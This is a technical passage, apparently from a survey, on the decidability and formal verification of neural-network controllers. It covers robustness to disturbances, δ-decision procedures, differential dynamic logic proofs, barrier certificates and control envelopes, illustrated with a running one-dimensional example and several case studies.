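Gumbau Mezquita answers that halting is not enough. He grants that one can, in principle, check a single finite system that always halts, but in his view a self-improving AI needs a guarantee covering every finite system it might become. He cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. This is a serious answer for an AI that rewrites itself without restriction. It has little bearing on a controller whose weights stay fixed after training, because the engineer then needs a proof about only that one system.

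The halting requirement is harder to apply to control. Each pass through a network halts, but the control loop is supposed to keep running, as in a pacemaker. A designer can satisfy the requirement by fixing a horizon, such as the duration of one landing. Reachability then becomes decidable for a ReLU network controlling a linear plant in discrete rounds, and the ladder of time bounds describes the computation required. For a system that must run indefinitely, a guarantee that each command arrives does not show that the commands keep the plant safe.

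Accepting only systems in a provable subclass also means rejecting some that are safe. Pérez-Acle measured this loss on models with three to five states, for which exact answers are available. A crude rule that accepts a model only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it never accepted an unsafe model, but the share of safe models it accepted fell from 71.9 per cent with three states to 47.3 per cent with five. A less crude rule would accept more of them. Software engineers already tolerate this kind of loss. The eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before an operating system loads them into its kernel, admits only those it can prove safe and so rejects some harmless ones.

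## The view that undecidability disappears once small disturbances are allowed

The network that simulates a Turing machine in a bounded cube works only with exact numbers, and no sensor or aircraft is that accurate. According to *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (Blanc and Bournez, 2023), verification tools also often finished on practical problems even though the theory did not guarantee that they would. Such observations led researchers to conjecture that undecidability arises only in systems with unlimited sensitivity to tiny perturbations, and so never in real ones. The conjecture is largely right under one definition of a disturbance and wrong under another.

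### Disturbed systems and robust safety

Suppose a closed loop runs in rounds, x₍k+1₎ = F(x₍k₎). Its ε-perturbed system allows every sequence of states in which each new state lies within ε of the place where F would put it:

|x₍k+1₎ − F(x₍k₎)| < ε.

In continuous time, the closed loop x' = f(x) becomes x' = f(x) + d(t), where the disturbance d(t) can vary in any way as long as its size never exceeds ε. This is a worst-case model, so it includes disturbances that always point in the most harmful direction, however unlikely they are.

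A system is robustly safe if, for some ε > 0, no trajectory of the ε-perturbed system leads from the initial set to the unsafe set. ε can be arbitrarily small, but the same ε must work for all starting states and all times. A smaller disturbance allows fewer trajectories, so a system that is safe under disturbances of size ε is also safe under smaller ones.

The running example with initial set A (|x| ≤ 0.8) is robustly safe. To the right of 1/2, the closed loop is x' = x − 1 + d. Without a disturbance, the state at x = 0.8 drifts back towards zero at a rate of 0.2, so a constant disturbance of d = 0.2 only holds it in place. A larger constant disturbance carries it to the unsafe set at x = 2. The system therefore stays safe from every starting point in A under any disturbance of magnitude up to 0.2.

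### Two searches, one of which finishes

Martin Fränzle proved in 1999 that robustness makes reachability decidable for a class of hybrid systems. In 2001 Eugene Asarin and Ahmed Bouajjani proved the same for several models, including Turing machines and piecewise affine maps. The proof for a bounded domain runs two searches in parallel. One simulates trajectories to find danger, as described earlier for unsafe systems, and the other is for a proof of safety on a grid.

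For a loop in rounds, the grid search divides the domain into cells of width w. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of F, so that moving the input by a distance r moves the output by at most L·r, where distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. The search draws an arrow from cell C to cell C' if F sends the centre of C to a point within (L+1)w/2 of the centre of C'. Because the domain is bounded, there are finitely many cells, and a computer can find every cell that can be reached from the initial set by following arrows.

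Exact trajectories always follow the arrows. A state x in cell C is at most w/2 from the centre of C, so F(x) is at most Lw/2 from the image of that centre. F(x) is also at most w/2 from the centre of the cell it lands in. The image of C's centre is therefore at most (L+1)w/2 from the centre of that cell, which is the limit for drawing an arrow. If no path of arrows leads from a cell that touches the initial set to a cell that touches the unsafe set, the system is safe. This holds for unlimited time, because even an infinite trajectory visits only this finite set of cells.

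Conversely, every path of arrows is close to a disturbed trajectory. Moving from centre to centre departs from F by at most (L+1)w/2 in each round. The first and last points of the path may have to move from the cell centres onto the initial and unsafe sets, which raises the error to at most (L+1)w. Suppose the system tolerates disturbances of size ε, and the initial and unsafe sets do not overlap. If w is smaller than ε/(L+1), a path to the unsafe set would give a disturbed trajectory that this tolerance rules out, so no such path exists and the grid proves safety.

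The algorithm does not need ε as an input. It begins with a coarse grid and halves the cell width until no path leads to danger. The cells that the arrows reach from the initial set then form an invariant region, which no trajectory can leave. If the system is robustly safe and its domain is bounded, the search finds such a region after finitely many halvings. If the system is unsafe, the simulation finds a dangerous trajectory.

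In continuous time, F becomes the motion of the closed loop over a short time h, and the algorithm also encloses the states in between. A jump of size η at the end of the interval can be spread over the interval as a push of at most η/h + Lη, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of f. The same argument then applies. Blanc and Bournez extend the theory to continuous-time and hybrid systems in general. Whether the domain is bounded matters more than whether time is discrete or continuous. On an unbounded domain, a system can store its data as widely spaced whole numbers and correct small errors as it goes, so it can compute despite the noise.

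Asarin and Bouajjani's treatment of Turing machines shows that noise prevents a machine from relying on unlimited memory. In their n-perturbed machine, as Blanc and Bournez describe it, any symbol more than n cells from the head may change before each step. Noise of about 4⁻ⁿ has much the same effect on a tape stored in base-4 digits, because it scrambles everything beyond roughly the nth digit. If the noise doesn't change the result, the machine never depended on the distant tape. Its memory was effectively finite, so a computer can work through all its configurations.

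### The same noise, without the promise

The theorem makes reachability decidable by excluding systems in which infinitesimal noise changes the answer. Adding such noise to every system is not enough. Asarin and Bouajjani also studied the relation "y is reachable from x under every disturbance ε > 0, however small" without assuming that the system is robust. The grid search can confirm in finite time that this relation fails. But Blanc and Bournez report that every problem whose no-answers a search can confirm can be expressed as such a relation, including whether a program runs forever. Reachability under infinitesimal noise is therefore still undecidable in general, although a search can now confirm the no-answers instead of the yes-answers.

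In 2000, Henzinger and Raskin proved that reachability for rectangular automata remains undecidable under a different notion of robustness, which concerns which trajectories count as behaviours of the system. They assumed that a hybrid automaton cannot distinguish between sufficiently similar trajectories. A trajectory therefore counts only as part of a tube, an open set of similar trajectories, most of which the automaton must also accept. The traditional undecidability proofs fail under this rule because they encode a computation as one exact trajectory. Henzinger and Raskin repaired the proofs by encoding each computation as a whole tube.

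The two results are compatible. A longer computation can use a thinner tube, so there is no fixed level of noise to erase its memory. The tube rule also removes trajectories from the model, whereas the ε-perturbed system adds them. Adding them seems better for certifying a controller, because wind and sensor error push the state onto trajectories that the ideal equation does not have, and a certificate should cover those too. Under the tube rule, a crash that follows from only one exact starting state would not count. Henzinger and Raskin's theorem is still a reason not to claim that every kind of fuzziness makes verification decidable.

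### Answers with a tolerance

Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke took another route in 2012. Instead of assuming that a system is robust, they changed what the algorithm has to answer. Suppose one wants to know whether a closed loop is safe up to time T. Let D be the formula stating that some starting state in the initial set leads to an unsafe state at some time between 0 and T. Given a tolerance δ > 0, a δ-decision procedure returns one of two answers:

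- **D is false.** This answer is exact, and the system is safe up to time T.
- **D becomes true when every inequality in it is relaxed by δ.** The system may be unsafe, or it may be safe with so little margin that the relaxation creates a path to danger.

If D is false but its relaxed version is true, both answers are correct and the procedure may give either. Without this overlap, the procedure would have to recognise borderline cases exactly, which is impossible with finite numerical precision.

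A short calculation shows why the overlap is enough. One can convert D into a number r that is at least 0 whenever D is true. An inequality e ≥ 0 becomes the number e, "and" becomes the smaller of two numbers, and "or" becomes the larger. "There is some state in this box" becomes a maximum over the box, and "for all states in this box" becomes a minimum. Platzer and Qian (2026), in *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization*, call r a degree of truth. A computer can calculate these maxima and minima to any accuracy if the functions are computable and the box is closed and bounded.

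No algorithm can always tell whether r is exactly 0, but an algorithm can find a rational number q that differs from r by less than δ/2. If q < −δ/2, then r is negative, so D is false. Otherwise r > −δ, so relaxing the inequalities by δ makes D true. One of these cases always applies, so the procedure stops.

### Sigmoids and the exponential function

The tolerance is especially useful for networks with smooth units. A sigmoid unit replaces max(0, z) with 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and tanh is a rescaled version of the same curve. Both use the exponential function. Tarski's decision procedure for the real numbers covers only addition, multiplication and order. He left open whether a procedure exists when the exponential function is added, and nobody has settled the question since.

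In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) show how a sigmoid network leads to this problem. They write its layers as formulas with exponentials and conclude that reachability for one pass is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This unproven conjecture concerns the algebraic relations that can hold between numbers and their exponentials. In 2023, Omri Isac and co-authors proved that, for a particular set of piecewise-smooth activation functions, the decidability of network verification is equivalent to Tarski's open problem, so a cleverer encoding of such networks cannot avoid it.

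For networks with one hidden layer, Ivanov and colleagues prove decidability without the conjecture. They rescale the inputs y so that all weights are whole numbers, then treat each e^y as a new variable. An expression such as e^(2y₁ + 3y₂) becomes a product of powers of these variables, so Tarski's procedure applies. The substitution fails with a second hidden layer because the output of one sigmoid then appears in the exponent of another.

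The theorem requires e^b to be rational whenever b is a hidden unit's bias (the constant added to its weighted sum) or a rescaled input bound. This condition is stricter than it looks, though Ivanov and colleagues call their assumptions mild. Computers store biases as rational numbers, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that e^b is irrational for every rational b except 0, so the theorem does not cover any stored network with a non-zero hidden bias. Changing each bias and input bound by an arbitrarily small amount can satisfy the condition, so in practice the exact theorem also depends on a small disturbance.

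These difficulties disappear when a tolerance is allowed, because a computer can evaluate an exponential to any number of digits. Ivanov and colleagues note that reachability for sigmoid networks of any depth is δ-decidable.

A decidable problem can still take too long to solve. Bournez and colleagues' width-6 theorem shows that verification stays NP-complete even with a tolerance, for sigmoid, tanh and the other common smooth activations. The answer must be "yes" if some input produces an output within δ of the target region, and "no" if every output is more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable for instances in between. A certificate for "yes" is an input whose output is within δ of the target. The checker calculates that output to within δ/4 and accepts if the result is at most 3δ/2 from the target. The calculated distance is at most 5δ/4 for such an input and more than 7δ/4 for any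 input in a "no" instance, so rounding cannot cause a wrong answer.

To prove hardness, Bournez and colleagues approximate their ReLU network of width 4 with smooth units, which adds two to the width. The gap between δ and 2δ absorbs the approximation error. The problem is hard even at a fixed tolerance, so the hardness does not come from demanding ever finer precision. The theorem covers a single pass, or multiple rounds when the bound on their number is written in unary. If the bound is written in binary, errors can grow so much that the required precision becomes doubly exponential in the length of the input, and the complexity is an open question.

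### How much memory a robust system needs

The grid proof shows that an algorithm exists, but the grid would often be too large to use. With six state variables and 1,000 cells along each axis, it has 10¹⁸ cells. Blanc and Bournez ask how much computation is necessary, and their answer depends on how small a disturbance the system can tolerate.

A system is polynomially robust if there is a polynomial q such that, for states that take n bits to write down, noise of size 2^(−q(n)) changes no reachability answer. The noise may be extremely small, but the number of digits needed to express it can grow only polynomially in n. For such systems on a bounded box, reachability over unlimited time is in PSPACE if F is locally Lipschitz and computable in polynomial time.

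The algorithm in the proof does not store the grid, which may have exponentially many cells. Naming one cell takes only polynomially many bits. To check whether a path of at most 2ᵏ arrows connects two cells, the algorithm tries every cell as a possible midpoint and checks each half of the path the same way, now with at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ arrows. It reuses its memory after each attempt, so it stores only one midpoint at a time for each level of the recursion, and the number of levels is also polynomial. The running time can still be exponential.

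Blanc proves that reachability for robust systems is PSPACE-complete, so this bound is the best possible in general. For discrete-time systems on rational numbers, this is completeness in the usual sense. For real-valued states, she uses a version of PSPACE in which the algorithm requests as many digits of a number as it needs, because no finite input can contain them all. Completeness in that sense holds in both discrete and continuous time. Assuming robustness therefore makes reachability decidable, but it remains as hard as any problem that can be solved with polynomial memory.

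These results link memory to precision, as the picture of a tape stored in digits suggests. In *The complexity of computing in continuous time*, Blanc and Bournez (2024) prove more generally that a problem is solvable with polynomial memory exactly when a numerically stable differential equation can simulate the solution using polynomial precision. Running time corresponds to a different kind of robustness. Their 2023 paper shows that reachability can be decided in polynomial time if the answers also stay the same under a polynomial limit on the length of trajectories. A controller that settles quickly may come close to satisfying this condition, but one that wanders for a long time before reaching danger does not.

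### Complete proofs in differential dynamic logic

A decision procedure gives an answer, but a certifier may prefer a proof that an independent program can check. Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a formal language for such proofs about hybrid systems. Its formulas can express safety, meaning that every run of a system satisfies a property, or reachability, meaning that some run does. Two papers from 2026 prove that robust statements of certain kinds always have proofs in dL, though the papers cover different statements.

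Abou El Wafa and Platzer define a fragment of dL whose syntax guarantees robustness. Claims may use only strict inequalities such as x > 0, and assumptions only weak ones such as x ≥ 0. A controller may test whether x lies between v − 0.1 and v + 0.1, but not whether x equals v exactly. A true claim in the fragment therefore remains true under a sufficiently small change to its variables, and the user never has to specify a margin. They prove that every true reachability statement in the fragment has a proof, including statements about systems that mix differential equations with discrete steps, run for unlimited time and repeat loops any number of times.

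For differential equations, their proof replaces the continuous motion by short straight steps of length h and keeps track of an error bound e. If m bounds the speed and ℓ bounds how sharply the speed varies with the state, each step changes the bound to

(1 + hℓ)e + ℓmh²/2.

The first term is the old error after it grows during the step, and the second is the new error from treating a curve as a straight line. The target is an open set, so any point where the trajectory reaches it is surrounded by a small region that also lies in the target. With sufficiently small steps, the approximate path ends inside that region, and a finite calculation proves that the real trajectory reaches the target.

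The theorem covers safety statements only if the system has no loops and its motion is bounded in space and time. Abou El Wafa and Platzer show why it must exclude loops. A program that starts at x = 0 and repeatedly adds 1 visits every natural number, so a safety statement about it can express a claim about all natural numbers. Matiyasevich's theorem states that no algorithm decides whether polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, so no proof system can prove all true claims of this kind. The grid theorem also does not cover this program, because the theorem requires a bounded domain and the program counts without limit.

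Platzer and Qian's main theorem is about the safety of polynomial differential equations with rational coefficients, over a finite time horizon, with bounded initial and safe sets defined by polynomial inequalities. If such a system is robustly safe in their sense, dL has a proof of its safety, and an algorithm finds it. They also explain that one cannot simply drop the robustness condition, because a complete method for exact safety would solve the bounded Skolem–Pisot problem, a long-standing question about whether the solution of a linear differential equation reaches zero within a given time.

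Their definition allows a trajectory to start on the edge of the safe set, as long as it is strictly inside at every later time. Consider a cart that starts at rest at x = 0, accelerates at a constant rate of 1 and must keep x ≥ 0 during the first time unit. Its position is t²/2, so it is safe. A constant backward push ε changes the position to t²/2 − εt, which is negative for a moment however small ε is. The system therefore fails the usual test with a disturbed equation, although the exact cart leaves the edge at once. Platzer and Qian compare three definitions:

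| Notion of robustness | Requirement over a finite horizon | The accelerating cart | Complete proof system | Reusable in every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Strictly inside the safe set at all times, including the start | Fails | Yes | No |
| Dynamics | Safe when the equation changes by up to some ε > 0 | Fails | None known | Yes |
| Topological | Inside the safe set at the start and strictly inside afterwards | Passes | Yes | Yes |

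The last column matters for controllers that run in rounds. The standard way to prove such a controller safe forever is to find a region in which every round begins and ends. A round may begin anywhere in the region, including on its edge, so a definition that requires a margin at the start does not work here. With Platzer and Qian's definition, the proof for one short round can serve for every round. Someone still has to supply the region, and the motion within each round must be robustly safe. The theorem also assumes a single polynomial equation, whereas a ReLU controller acting continuously produces a different affine equation in each of its linear regions. Platzer and Qian extend their result to motion confined to a given region, which covers each linear region separately but not the passage from one to the next.

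### A safe system that tolerates no push

The running example becomes more delicate with initial set B, |x| ≤ 1. The exact system is safe for unlimited time, as shown earlier. Now add a constant push ε > 0 to the trajectory from x = 1. The closed loop is x' = x − 1 + ε, and its solution is

x(t) = 1 + ε(eᵗ − 1).

This reaches the unsafe set at x = 2 when t = ln(1 + 1/ε). That takes 2.4 time units for ε = 0.1, 13.8 for ε = 10⁻⁶, and 27.6 for ε = 10⁻¹². No positive ε is small enough to prevent this, so the system is safe but not robustly safe.

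Neither search stops on this problem. The simulation finds no dangerous trajectory because there is none. On the grid, the cell containing x = 1 always has an arrow to the next cell up, and further arrows lead from there to 2. A finer grid only makes this path longer.

With a time limit T, set B tolerates every push smaller than 1/(eᵀ − 1), which is about 0.0068 for T = 5. A δ-decision procedure with δ = 10⁻⁶ has to report that the system is safe up to T = 10, because relaxing the initial set to |x| ≤ 1 + 10⁻⁶ lets the state reach only about 1.02 by then. For T = 20, the relaxed system reaches danger, so the procedure may return either answer. To guarantee the exact answer as T grows, δ has to shrink like e⁻ᵀ.

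The earlier proof that set B is safe forever still holds, and it needs no margin. The interval [−1, 1] is invariant because no trajectory can cross the constant ones at 1 and −1. Platzer and Qian point to an existing theorem that covers such cases. If a region defined by polynomial inequalities is invariant under a polynomial differential equation, an algorithm can find a proof of this in dL, even if the invariance is not robust. A system can therefore fail every test of robustness and still be provably safe. The grid fails because it cannot use the exact fact that x' = 0 at the endpoints.

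The proof is correct, but it has little practical value at the edge, x = 1, because no real device could stay there. Similar cases arise in any search for the largest safe set of starting states. If a starting state tolerates a small push, its close neighbours must also be safe, because a brief push could move the system onto any of their trajectories. A state on the edge of the largest safe set has unsafe neighbours, so it tolerates no push at all.

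### When the margin is unknown

Verification is decidable for robust systems, but the user cannot always check whether a system is robust. Asarin and Bouajjani's result on infinitesimal noise shows that no algorithm can decide robust safety for every system in the classes they studied. An engineer whose grid search has run for a week does not know whether it needs another hour or will never finish. Calling the problem decidable here seems to assume that the system is robust, which is part of what the engineer needs to find out.

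One reply is that the engineer doesn't need to know whether the system is robust. Any answer the grid search gives is correct regardless, and robustness only guarantees that the search will stop. Stefan Ratschan calls a problem quasi-decidable if some algorithm is correct whenever it stops and stops on every robust instance. He proved that safety verification is quasi-decidable for a broad class of nonlinear hybrid systems, a result that Abou El Wafa and Platzer cite as a forerunner of their own. Quasi-decidability is weaker than decidability but stronger than the undecidability theorems might suggest, because the algorithm can run forever only on systems whose safety depends on there being no disturbance at all.

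The engineer can also choose the tolerance in advance by fixing the cell width w, so that the grid search always ends. The search either proves that the system is safe or finds a path showing that disturbances no larger than (L+1)w could drive the system into the unsafe set. Platzer and Qian prove a similar theorem for their polynomial systems over a finite horizon. The user specifies how far from the unsafe set the trajectories should stay at each moment, and the algorithm reports either that the system is robustly safe or that it fails to keep this distance.

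An engineer usually knows roughly what tolerance matters, because sensors and actuators have known error limits. A system that fails at that tolerance needs changing, even if it is safe under the exact equation. In the running example, the remedy is to remove a thin strip from each end of set B. With |x| ≤ 0.999 as the initial set, the controller tolerates every push up to 0.001, and the grid search finishes.

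## The view that proofs for particular controllers are enough

Undecidability rules out a single verification procedure that works for all controllers, but an engineer who has to certify an insulin pump needs a proof for only one network and can choose which. If nobody can prove that a trained network is safe, the engineer can retrain it, repair it or replace it with one that is easier to analyse. Melo and colleagues made the same argument in their reply about AI alignment. However, if a controller runs indefinitely, the proof has to cover unlimited time in a finite number of steps.

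### A barrier that no trajectory crosses

Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed a way to prove safety without computing the reachable states. A barrier certificate is a differentiable function B(x) of the state with three properties:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every state in the initial set.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- Wherever B(x) = 0, the value of B falls along the trajectory, so ∇B(x)·f(x) < 0.

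Here x' = f(x) is the closed loop, and ∇B is the list of partial derivatives of B, so the product in the last line is the rate at which B changes as the system moves.

Suppose a trajectory led from the initial set to an unsafe state. B would start at or below zero and end above it, so there would be a last moment at which B = 0, after which B would stay positive. But B is falling at that moment, so it must be negative immediately afterwards. This contradiction rules out the trajectory. The argument does not depend on how long the trajectory takes, so it covers all t ≥ 0.

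In the running example with initial set A (|x| ≤ 0.8), the function B(x) = x² − 0.81 is a barrier certificate. It is at most 0.64 − 0.81 = −0.17 on the initial set and at least 4 − 0.81 = 3.19 on the unsafe set, |x| ≥ 2. It is zero only at x = 0.9 and x = −0.9. At 0.9 the closed loop gives x' = 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so B changes at the rate 2 · 0.9 · (−0.1) = −0.18. By symmetry, the rate is the same at −0.9. Since B is decreasing wherever it is zero, no trajectory that starts in A can ever reach the unsafe set.

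The certificate also covers disturbances. A push d changes the rate at 0.9 to 1.8(d − 0.1), which is negative for every d below 0.1. The system tolerates pushes up to 0.2, so this certificate proves only half of the margin. With x² − 0.64 as the certificate, the same calculation covers every push below 0.2.

The strict inequality in the third property is important. Prajna and Jadbabaie allow the rate to be zero where B = 0, which is slightly too weak. Take the system x' = 1 with the starting state −1, the unsafe state 1 and B(x) = x³. B is zero only at x = 0, where its rate of change is 3x² = 0, so the weaker condition holds, but the trajectory from −1 still reaches the unsafe state.

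Their paper also gives a stricter version, which avoids the problem by requiring that B never increases anywhere in the domain. Any weighted average of two such certificates is also a certificate, so convex optimisation can be used to search for one. But the stricter version excludes many simple functions, including x² − 0.81 in the running example, which increases along trajectories wherever |x| > 1. A valid B for this example must have its peaks at x = 1 and x = −1 and still be higher at 2 than at 0.8. With u = 4 − x², the polynomial u⁹/3 − u¹⁰/10 + 100 meets these conditions on the interval from −2 to 2, but it has degree 20 in x rather than 2.

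For polynomial systems, Prajna and Jadbabaie automate the search. They fix the degree of B and leave its coefficients unknown. Wherever a polynomial must be non-negative, they require it to be a sum of squares, so that semidefinite programming, a standard form of convex optimisation, can find the coefficients. For a fixed degree, the amount of computation grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. But some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares, so the search can miss a valid certificate. A ReLU controller adds another difficulty because its closed loop is not a single polynomial system.

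### An exact test for a given region

Mitio Nagumo proved in 1942 that a closed region is invariant under a Lipschitz equation exactly when the velocity everywhere on the boundary points inward or along it. Jouret, Saoud and Olaru (2023), in *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers*, show that checking this condition at finitely many boundary points is enough for a ReLU network controlling a linear plant under continuous actuation.

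They consider regions with flat faces. The network's linear regions divide each face into pieces, and the closed loop is affine on each piece. The outward part of the velocity is therefore also affine, so it is largest at a corner of the piece. No trajectory can escape through the face if this outward part is zero or negative at every corner, and if it is positive at some corner, a trajectory escapes there.

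In the running example the plant is linear and the region is an interval, so the only corners are its two ends. The interval from −1 to 1, which is initial set B, passes because the velocity at both ends is zero. The interval from −2 to 2 fails because the velocity at 2 is +1, and a trajectory starting at 1.5 escapes. This failure does not show whether trajectories that start in |x| ≤ 0.8 escape. The test only decides whether a proposed region is invariant, so someone still has to propose a suitable one.

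The test scales better with the size of the network than with the number of state variables. Jouret and colleagues trained controllers to steer a robot around two obstacles in a plane. On a 2016 laptop, the test took 28 seconds for a network with 32 hidden neurons and about 76 minutes for one with 512. They then kept the network at 16 neurons and applied the test to a chain of wagons connected by springs. The time rose from 6 seconds with two state variables to 27 minutes with eight, partly because the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

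### Learning a certificate and then checking it

For nonlinear plants, it is often unclear what a suitable region or barrier function would look like. A second neural network can then serve as the certificate. The usual method alternates between two programs:

1. A learner samples states and adjusts the certificate network until the barrier conditions hold at all the samples.
2. A verifier searches the whole state space for a state that violates a condition.
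3. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds it to the samples and trains again. If the verifier proves that there is none, the network is a valid certificate.

Mistakes in training cannot lead to a false proof, because soundness depends only on the verifier. The verifier's hardest task is to find an upper bound for ∇B(x)·f(x, π(x)) over whole regions. This expression combines the gradient of the certificate network, the plant's equation and the controller network.

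A common approach is to divide the space into cells and work out the range of each factor in each cell. In the running example, take B(x) = x² − 0.81 and the cell from 0.85 to 0.95. The gradient 2x lies between 1.7 and 1.9, and the velocity x − 1 lies between −0.15 and −0.05. Their product is therefore at most −0.085, which verifies the condition for every state in the cell. On the wider cell from 0.7 to 1.1, the velocity can be as high as 0.1, and the upper bound on the product is 0.22. This bound is too loose to verify the condition, so the verifier has to split the cell.

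Jouret and colleagues point out that a failed search for a certificate may mean that none exists or only that the learner missed it. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) note in *Training with Hard Constraints* that some verifiers work with a small tolerance and can report violations that are not real, which causes extra rounds of training.

Kong and colleagues use the verifier's bounds in training. They compute the worst possible violation in each cell and train to reduce the sum of these violations. When the sum reaches zero, the certificate is proved. Their plants are subject to random noise, so the certificate V guarantees only a probability. V must be non-negative everywhere, at most 1 on the initial set and at least β on the unsafe set, and it must decrease on average until the system reaches a goal. The probability of reaching the goal before entering the unsafe set is then at least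 1 − 1/β. With β = 20, for example, V starts at 1 or less and its average never rises, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20.

They compared their method with one that Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina published in 2025. The test system had linear average motion, and the required probability was 95 per cent.

| State variables | Cells, 2025 method | Time, 2025 method | Cells, 2026 method | Time, 2026 method |
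|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92,911 | 54 seconds | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 434,186 | out of memory | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | not run | not run | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | not run | not run | 342,208 | 32 hours |

The newer method is clearly better on this system, but the growth in its running time suggests that six variables would take a very long time. On an inverted pendulum with two state variables, it used fewer cells than the 2025 method but took about three times as long. Kong and colleagues trained the controller and the certificate together for systems with two and three variables. The largest case, a tilt-rotor aircraft changing from near-hover to forward flight, took about 23 hours.

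They also reached ten variables in about 94 seconds by checking a million random states instead of cells, but this gives a weaker guarantee. With very high confidence, the conditions hold everywhere except on a part of the state space that a random sample has at most a 0.013 per cent chance of hitting. The method proves nothing about that part, and even a small gap in a barrier could let a trajectory through. For a certifier who needs a proof, the relevant figure from this work is therefore five variables.

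Changing the controller can be more productive than searching further for a proof. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) consider controllers that divide the state space into boxes and give one fixed command in each. If an enclosure of the reachable states touches the unsafe set, their algorithm works backwards to find an earlier round in which a different command would have avoided the danger. It then changes the command only in the boxes concerned. If the states reachable in one round all lie within the enclosure for the previous round, later rounds can add no new states, so the proof covers unlimited time. The procedure always stops, but sometimes returns "unknown". It repaired unsafe controllers for cruise control, docking and driving.

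### Reusing a proof from control theory

For some plants, control engineers have already worked out which commands are safe. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) use this knowledge in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* to avoid searching for a certificate. Their method, VerSAILLE, begins with a control envelope, a rule that specifies the permitted commands in each state without choosing between them. Someone proves once, in differential dynamic logic, that every controller that stays within the envelope is safe, and then has to show only that the network stays within it.

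The main example is a car following another car. Let p be the gap between them, v the rate at which the gap changes (negative when it is closing), and a the relative acceleration, so that p' = v and v' = a. The controller chooses a new value of a between −100 and 100 at least every 0.1 seconds, and positive values act to widen the gap. At full braking, a = 100, the cars come v²/200 closer before the gap stops closing. The safe region is therefore p > 0 and p ≥ v²/200. The envelope always permits full braking. It permits any other command if the gap would stay above zero for the next 0.1 seconds and the state would still be in the safe region at the end of that time.

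A program called ModelPlex converts the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the chosen command. The network has to satisfy this formula in every state of the safe region. At p = 5 and v = −25, for example, the braking distance is 625/200 = 3.125, so the state is in the region. After 0.1 seconds the gap will be 2.5 + 0.005a and the rate −25 + 0.1a, and the new state is in the region if

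200(2.5 + 0.005a) ≥ (−25 + 0.1a)².

This holds for permitted values of a from about 21.6 upwards, so the network must brake with at least 22 per cent of full strength here. The condition concerns a single pass through the network and no longer includes the differential equation.

The proof for unlimited time then works by induction. The car starts in the safe region, and the network issues a command that the envelope permits. The proof about the envelope establishes that the gap stays positive until the next decision and that the car is still in the safe region then. The same reasoning applies to every later round. Teuber and colleagues prove this transfer for a wide class of networks, including those with ReLU and sigmoid units.

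Tarski's procedure can decide whether a piecewise polynomial network, such as any ReLU network, obeys an envelope written in polynomial arithmetic. This does not contradict the undecidability theorems, because obeying a particular envelope is sufficient for safety but not necessary. A network that violates the envelope might still be safe, for example if it does so only in states that the closed loop never visits. Tarski's procedure does not cover sigmoid networks, although the transfer does.

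Tarski's procedure is also far too slow for a network with hundreds of units, and fast network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but the envelope contains v². Teuber and colleagues enclose the curved conditions between straight-line approximations and pass the resulting linear problems to a fast verifier. The approximations can produce false alarms. Each alarm comes with a region where the network is affine, so an exact solver can check the alarm using only the network's inputs as variables (two for the cruise controller). This check makes the method complete for ReLU networks.

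Teuber and colleagues trained a cruise controller with four layers of 64 units. The verification tool took 87 seconds to find that the network was unsafe, and about 3 per cent of inputs led to unsafe commands. They then retrained the network twice, starting about 13 per cent of the training runs in the regions where it had failed. The new network stayed within the envelope except at very small gaps, below 0.08, and the check took 124 seconds. Because the car might reach such gaps, the guarantee for unlimited time depends on a backup controller that takes over there and brakes fully. Six general-purpose solvers failed on both networks by running out of memory, exceeding 12 hours or returning "unknown".

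The largest test used existing networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Each has 270 ReLU units, and there is a separate network for each previous piece of advice. Teuber and colleagues took the envelope from earlier work on collision avoidance and analysed eight of the networks for an intruder in level flight. The two networks that follow "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe. In one case the network advises a climb and then reverses to a steep descent, and a near collision follows six seconds later. Even the two networks that were safe for an intruder in level flight have counterexamples when the intruder is climbing or descending.

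A third test shows why good performance in simulation is not enough. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and the airship did not crash in 30,000 time steps. The verifier then found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space. The training had used uniformly random gusts, which almost never produce the dangerous sequences.

These experiments suggest that proofs for particular controllers are feasible, at least with few state variables and a known envelope. They also show that ordinary training often produces unsafe controllers, which cannot be proved safe. Teuber and colleagues say that the main obstacle to further case studies is a shortage of neural controllers that are safe for unlimited time.

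### Safe systems that have no certificate

The freedom to choose a controller is less useful if safe controllers often lack a certificate of the required form. This happens in the running example with initial set B, |x| ≤ 1. A barrier function B(x) would need B(1) ≤ 0 and B(2) > 0. Let z be the last point between 1 and 2 at which B(x) is zero. B(x) is positive just to the right of z, so its slope at z cannot be negative. The state at z either moves to the right or, if z = 1, stands still. B(x) is therefore not falling along the trajectory at z, which violates the strict condition. The weaker condition, that B(x) never increases along a trajectory, fails too. Every state between 1 and 2 moves to the right, so under that condition B(2) could not exceed B(1).

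So no barrier certificate of either kind exists for this system, whatever its degree or the size of the network, although Nagumo's test proves the system safe in one step. This is because a strict certificate on a bounded region would also prove the system safe under some small enough disturbance, but from this initial set, arbitrarily small disturbances can make the system unsafe.

Prajna and Rantzer (2005), in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, prove a converse theorem giving conditions under which every safe system has a barrier certificate. The closed loop must be continuously differentiable, and the domain, the initial set and the unsafe set must be closed and bounded. Some function must also strictly decrease along trajectories everywhere in the domain.

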